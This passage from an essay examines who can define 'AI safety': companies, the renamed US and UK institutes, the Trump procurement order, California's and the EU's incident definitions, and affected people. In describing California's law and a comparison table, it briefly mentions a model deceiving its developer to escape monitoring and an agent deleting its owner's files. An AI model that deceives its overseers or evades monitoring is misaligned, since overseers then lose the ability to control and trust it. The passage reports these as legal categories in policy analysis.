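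A hypothetical welfare office uses software that wrongly flags one honest claimant in 100 for fraud. Few people suffer if a caseworker checks each flag before the office acts, but if the office stops payments automatically, the same software could leave hundreds of families without money for food. An expert who tested only the software would find no difference between the two arrangements.

This is a strong argument about what safety researchers should study, but it only partly answers the question in the article's title. A sociologist may understand the welfare office better than a computer scientist, but neither is entitled to decide how many honest claimants may go hungry so that the office can catch more fraud.

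### Companies

AI companies apply the word "safe" to more cases than anyone else. Their contractors label replies as safe or unsafe, following prescriptive guidelines or their own judgement, and the models learn from the labels. The companies can't wait for philosophers or legislatures to finish arguing, because their chatbots have to answer or refuse each request as it arrives. They also see strange cases that no outsider would think of, and they are responsible for what their products do.

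This gives a company a good claim to decide what its own product will refuse, much as a newspaper may decide what it will print. It does not follow that the company may decide what counts as safe for everybody else. If the novelist's chatbot rejects her insult, its makers are entitled to say that they do not offer that, but if they call the insult unsafe, they are making a claim that she is free to reject.

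Companies also gain or lose money depending on the definition they choose, and they can change it without telling anyone. Lazar and Nelson note in their abstract that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. A company that does this may have changed what it treats as safety in practice without changing the definition on its website. Ahmed says on the podcast that companies favour regulating themselves, for example by paying people to write malicious requests and then training models to refuse them. The company then decides what counts as malicious, so it is unlikely to fail its own test in a way it had not anticipated.

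Competition gives users a little control, because the novelist can try another chatbot and a company that loses enough novelists may loosen its policy. People who do not use the product lack this control. For example, a woman whose former partner makes fake pictures of her cannot protect herself by switching products.

### Governments and the renamed institutes

An elected government has a better claim than any company to bind people who disagree with it. But a government can make a speech, rename an office, set purchasing terms or pass a law, and only some of these actions are binding. Between February and July 2025, the American and British governments did the first three, with quite different effects on the concept of safety.

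At the AI summit in Paris in February, the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety, the title of the conference in Britain two years before, but about AI opportunity. He added that not all concerns about safety would be dropped, but that focus mattered. Vance was proposing a new agenda without redefining "AI safety", and he relied on his listeners already having an idea of what it meant.

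Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the government had included biased outputs among the harms to society that the institute would examine, so the stated remit had narrowed. Yet the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change.

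Kyle's statement is plausible if bias had never been a large part of the work, and Nelson had already complained to Albergotti that the British institute was narrowing the meaning of AI safety. Later in 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. This work goes beyond security in Lin and colleagues' sense, which covers only deliberate attacks, because a system can escape control without any attacker. The institute's name changed and its official agenda shrank, but its staff probably kept much the same concept of AI safety.

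The American change went further. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, had described its subject as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new centre would make voluntary testing agreements with companies and focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems and guard against other governments' burdensome regulation of American technology.

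This description no longer mentioned individual rights and now included a duty to defend American companies abroad. The office's purpose had changed along with its name, but safety had not been redefined. An office that drops the word makes no claim about its meaning, which leaves companies and campaigners with more influence over it.

President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats ideas about diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to both. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures of them.

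The 2025 order changes the meaning of "bias". Suppose a developer adjusts a model so that it no longer assumes that surgeons are men. Under the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, this would count as reducing bias, but an official applying the order might see it as adding bias. The order does not define "safety" or cover problems such as an agent deleting its owner's files, though people who regard AI safety as a cover for censorship may welcome the change as a victory over "safety".

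The order applies only to what the government buys, and companies may sell other models to other customers. But a developer may find it cheaper to build one model that meets the government's terms than to maintain two. The government would then have used its power as a large customer to change what millions of private users see, even though its order gives it no standing over them.

Government policy also changes. President Biden's 2023 executive order put civil rights under the heading of safe AI. Less than two years later, his successor's order treated some of the earlier work against bias as the problem. It is more natural to say that the two administrations wanted different things from AI than that the meaning of "AI safety" changed between them. But anyone who thinks the government of the day fixes the meaning would have to say that it changed.

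### What a legal definition settles

Legislatures can make people follow a definition they dislike, but only under a particular law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. The Act defines a "critical safety incident", which developers of the most powerful models must report to the state, but it does not define "safety" itself.

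Broadly, the definition covers

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which for most purposes means a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident;
- theft of a model, or tampering with it, that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get round its developer's controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

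The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which it lists separately. Its own reporting category, the "serious incident", covers any incident or malfunction that leads to a person's death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

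| Hypothetical event | "Critical safety incident" in California | "Serious incident" in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's scan-reading system makes a mistake that kills one patient | No | Yes |
| A hiring system unlawfully rejects applicants because of their race | No | Yes, as a breach of fundamental rights |
| In ordinary use, a powerful model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe but harms nobody | Yes | Probably not |
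| A chatbot writes an insult for a novelist | No | No |

The hospital's lawyer would be right to say that no critical safety incident took place under Californian law, but the patient's family may also be right to call the system unsafe, because the law does not regulate how they use the word. Neither legislature has tried to define "safe" in general, and a court applying either law would gain nothing from a ruling on that definition.

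The EU requires companies to report unlawful discrimination without classifying it as a safety problem (second row of the table). This matters for the dispute between broad and narrow definitions because people who worry about bias don't need "safety" to include it in order to win legal protection there. They may need that in a country where the legislature is willing to act only on problems it classifies as "AI safety".

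Legal definitions also depend on definitions written outside the legislature. California requires large developers to publish a document explaining, among other things, how they take account of national and international standards and accepted industry practice. Standards committees and other companies, which California's voters did not elect, will therefore determine much of what a company does to comply.

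### The people who bear the risk

Vallor and Luger note that the Bletchley summit left out systems that governments consider "low risk", and ask to whom the risk is low. If an AI system can cause a woman to lose her home, it seems wrong to call it safe without asking her or anyone like her. Wang connects this with technology scholar Lucy Suchman's observation that writing about AI has tended to assume a universal human subject. The question of whose safety is at stake applies even to extinction, because measures that protect everyone from it can still harm some people more than others. For example, a ban on freely downloadable models might protect the whole world from an engineered disease but deprive a rural clinic of the only translation software it can afford.

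It is hard to find out what the people affected by AI think "safe" should mean. A popular chatbot affects hundreds of millions of people, and they disagree. A worried father, for example, wants a stricter filter than a novelist does. Future generations have the most at stake in human extinction, but they cannot take part in the discussion or choose representatives, so anyone who claims to speak for them is self-appointed.

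A workshop report from the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society says much work on AI safety has left out community advocacy groups, which may know a lot about AI's effects, but that their precise role is still unclear. It also asks how the public could stay involved with the rules developers use to train models, as citizens do with a constitution, partly by going to court or refusing to obey. One participant, Rishi Bommasani, suggested developers should first reveal more about how they build models, so people can see where it would be useful to intervene.

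Lawsuits and protests let people object to a definition but don't produce one, and a right to object is easier to justify than a right to define. A tenant whom a screening program has wrongly rejected can show that the "safe" program harmed her without proposing a general account of safety or claiming to represent other tenants. The father and the novelist can both complain about the same filter. This standing is modest, but each person has it separately, so nobody has to decide first who speaks for the group.

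In November 2023, Vice President Harris said that AI safety must deal with the full range of risks, including those to individuals, communities and vulnerable groups. Chen calls this clever politics, but fears that campaigners will lose by having their concerns included in someone else's definition. He draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of the 1940s, when the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" and defined it as freedom from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this definition made lawful violence seem legitimate, and reformers ended up improving police procedures instead of challenging what the police did. Chen expects something similar with AI, where campaigners who object to constant surveillance or the weakening of workers' power may be offered audits and reporting requirements.

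This is one historical comparison, and Chen does not show that the campaigners would get more by using another word. Official policy can also go beyond paperwork, since the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Still, he has identified a limit to broad definitions. Harris's version of AI safety covered a warehouse worker whose employer tracks her every movement, but it gave her no part in choosing the remedy. She might prefer no tracking to tracking that an auditor has approved.

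### Letting each body define its own term

Every claimant has some standing over something, so one solution is to let each define "safety" for its own purposes, as long as it says what it means. A standards body would define the word for engineers, a legislature for its courts and a company for its own policy. Queloz's argument partly supports this, because people with different concerns have reasons to use different concepts. Competent people already do roughly this, as the AEGIS paper did with "content safety".

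Most people will never read such definitions. Suppose a mother is choosing a homework chatbot for her 12-year-old son. The company's website describes the chatbot as safe, and a linked policy defines that as seldom producing offensive text. The company also says that the underlying model has passed a government institute's safety tests, which were about weapons and cyberattacks, and that the company has never had a critical safety incident, as the law defines one. All three claims are true, and the definitions are public. She concludes that the chatbot is safe for her son, but none of the claims covers whether it gives him wrong advice about his asthma or keeps him talking until two in the morning.

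Nobody has lied to her, and each body defined its term within its own area, but the word now reaches people who have not read the definitions. A legislature can expect lawyers to look up a definition, and a standards body can expect engineers to, but a company that advertises to parents cannot expect parents to. Having published a definition is therefore a much weaker excuse for the company.

The pluralist could reply that speakers should put the definition where the audience will see it. The ISO and IEC guide's advice about helmets applies well to chatbots. "This chatbot seldom produces offensive text" is hardly longer than "this chatbot is safe", and the mother would know at once what she still had to ask. Companies may be reluctant to switch, because the vaguer sentence sells more chatbots. A regulator could require the switch without deciding what safety really is. She would need only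 the standing to stop companies from misleading their customers, which consumer law in many countries already gives her.
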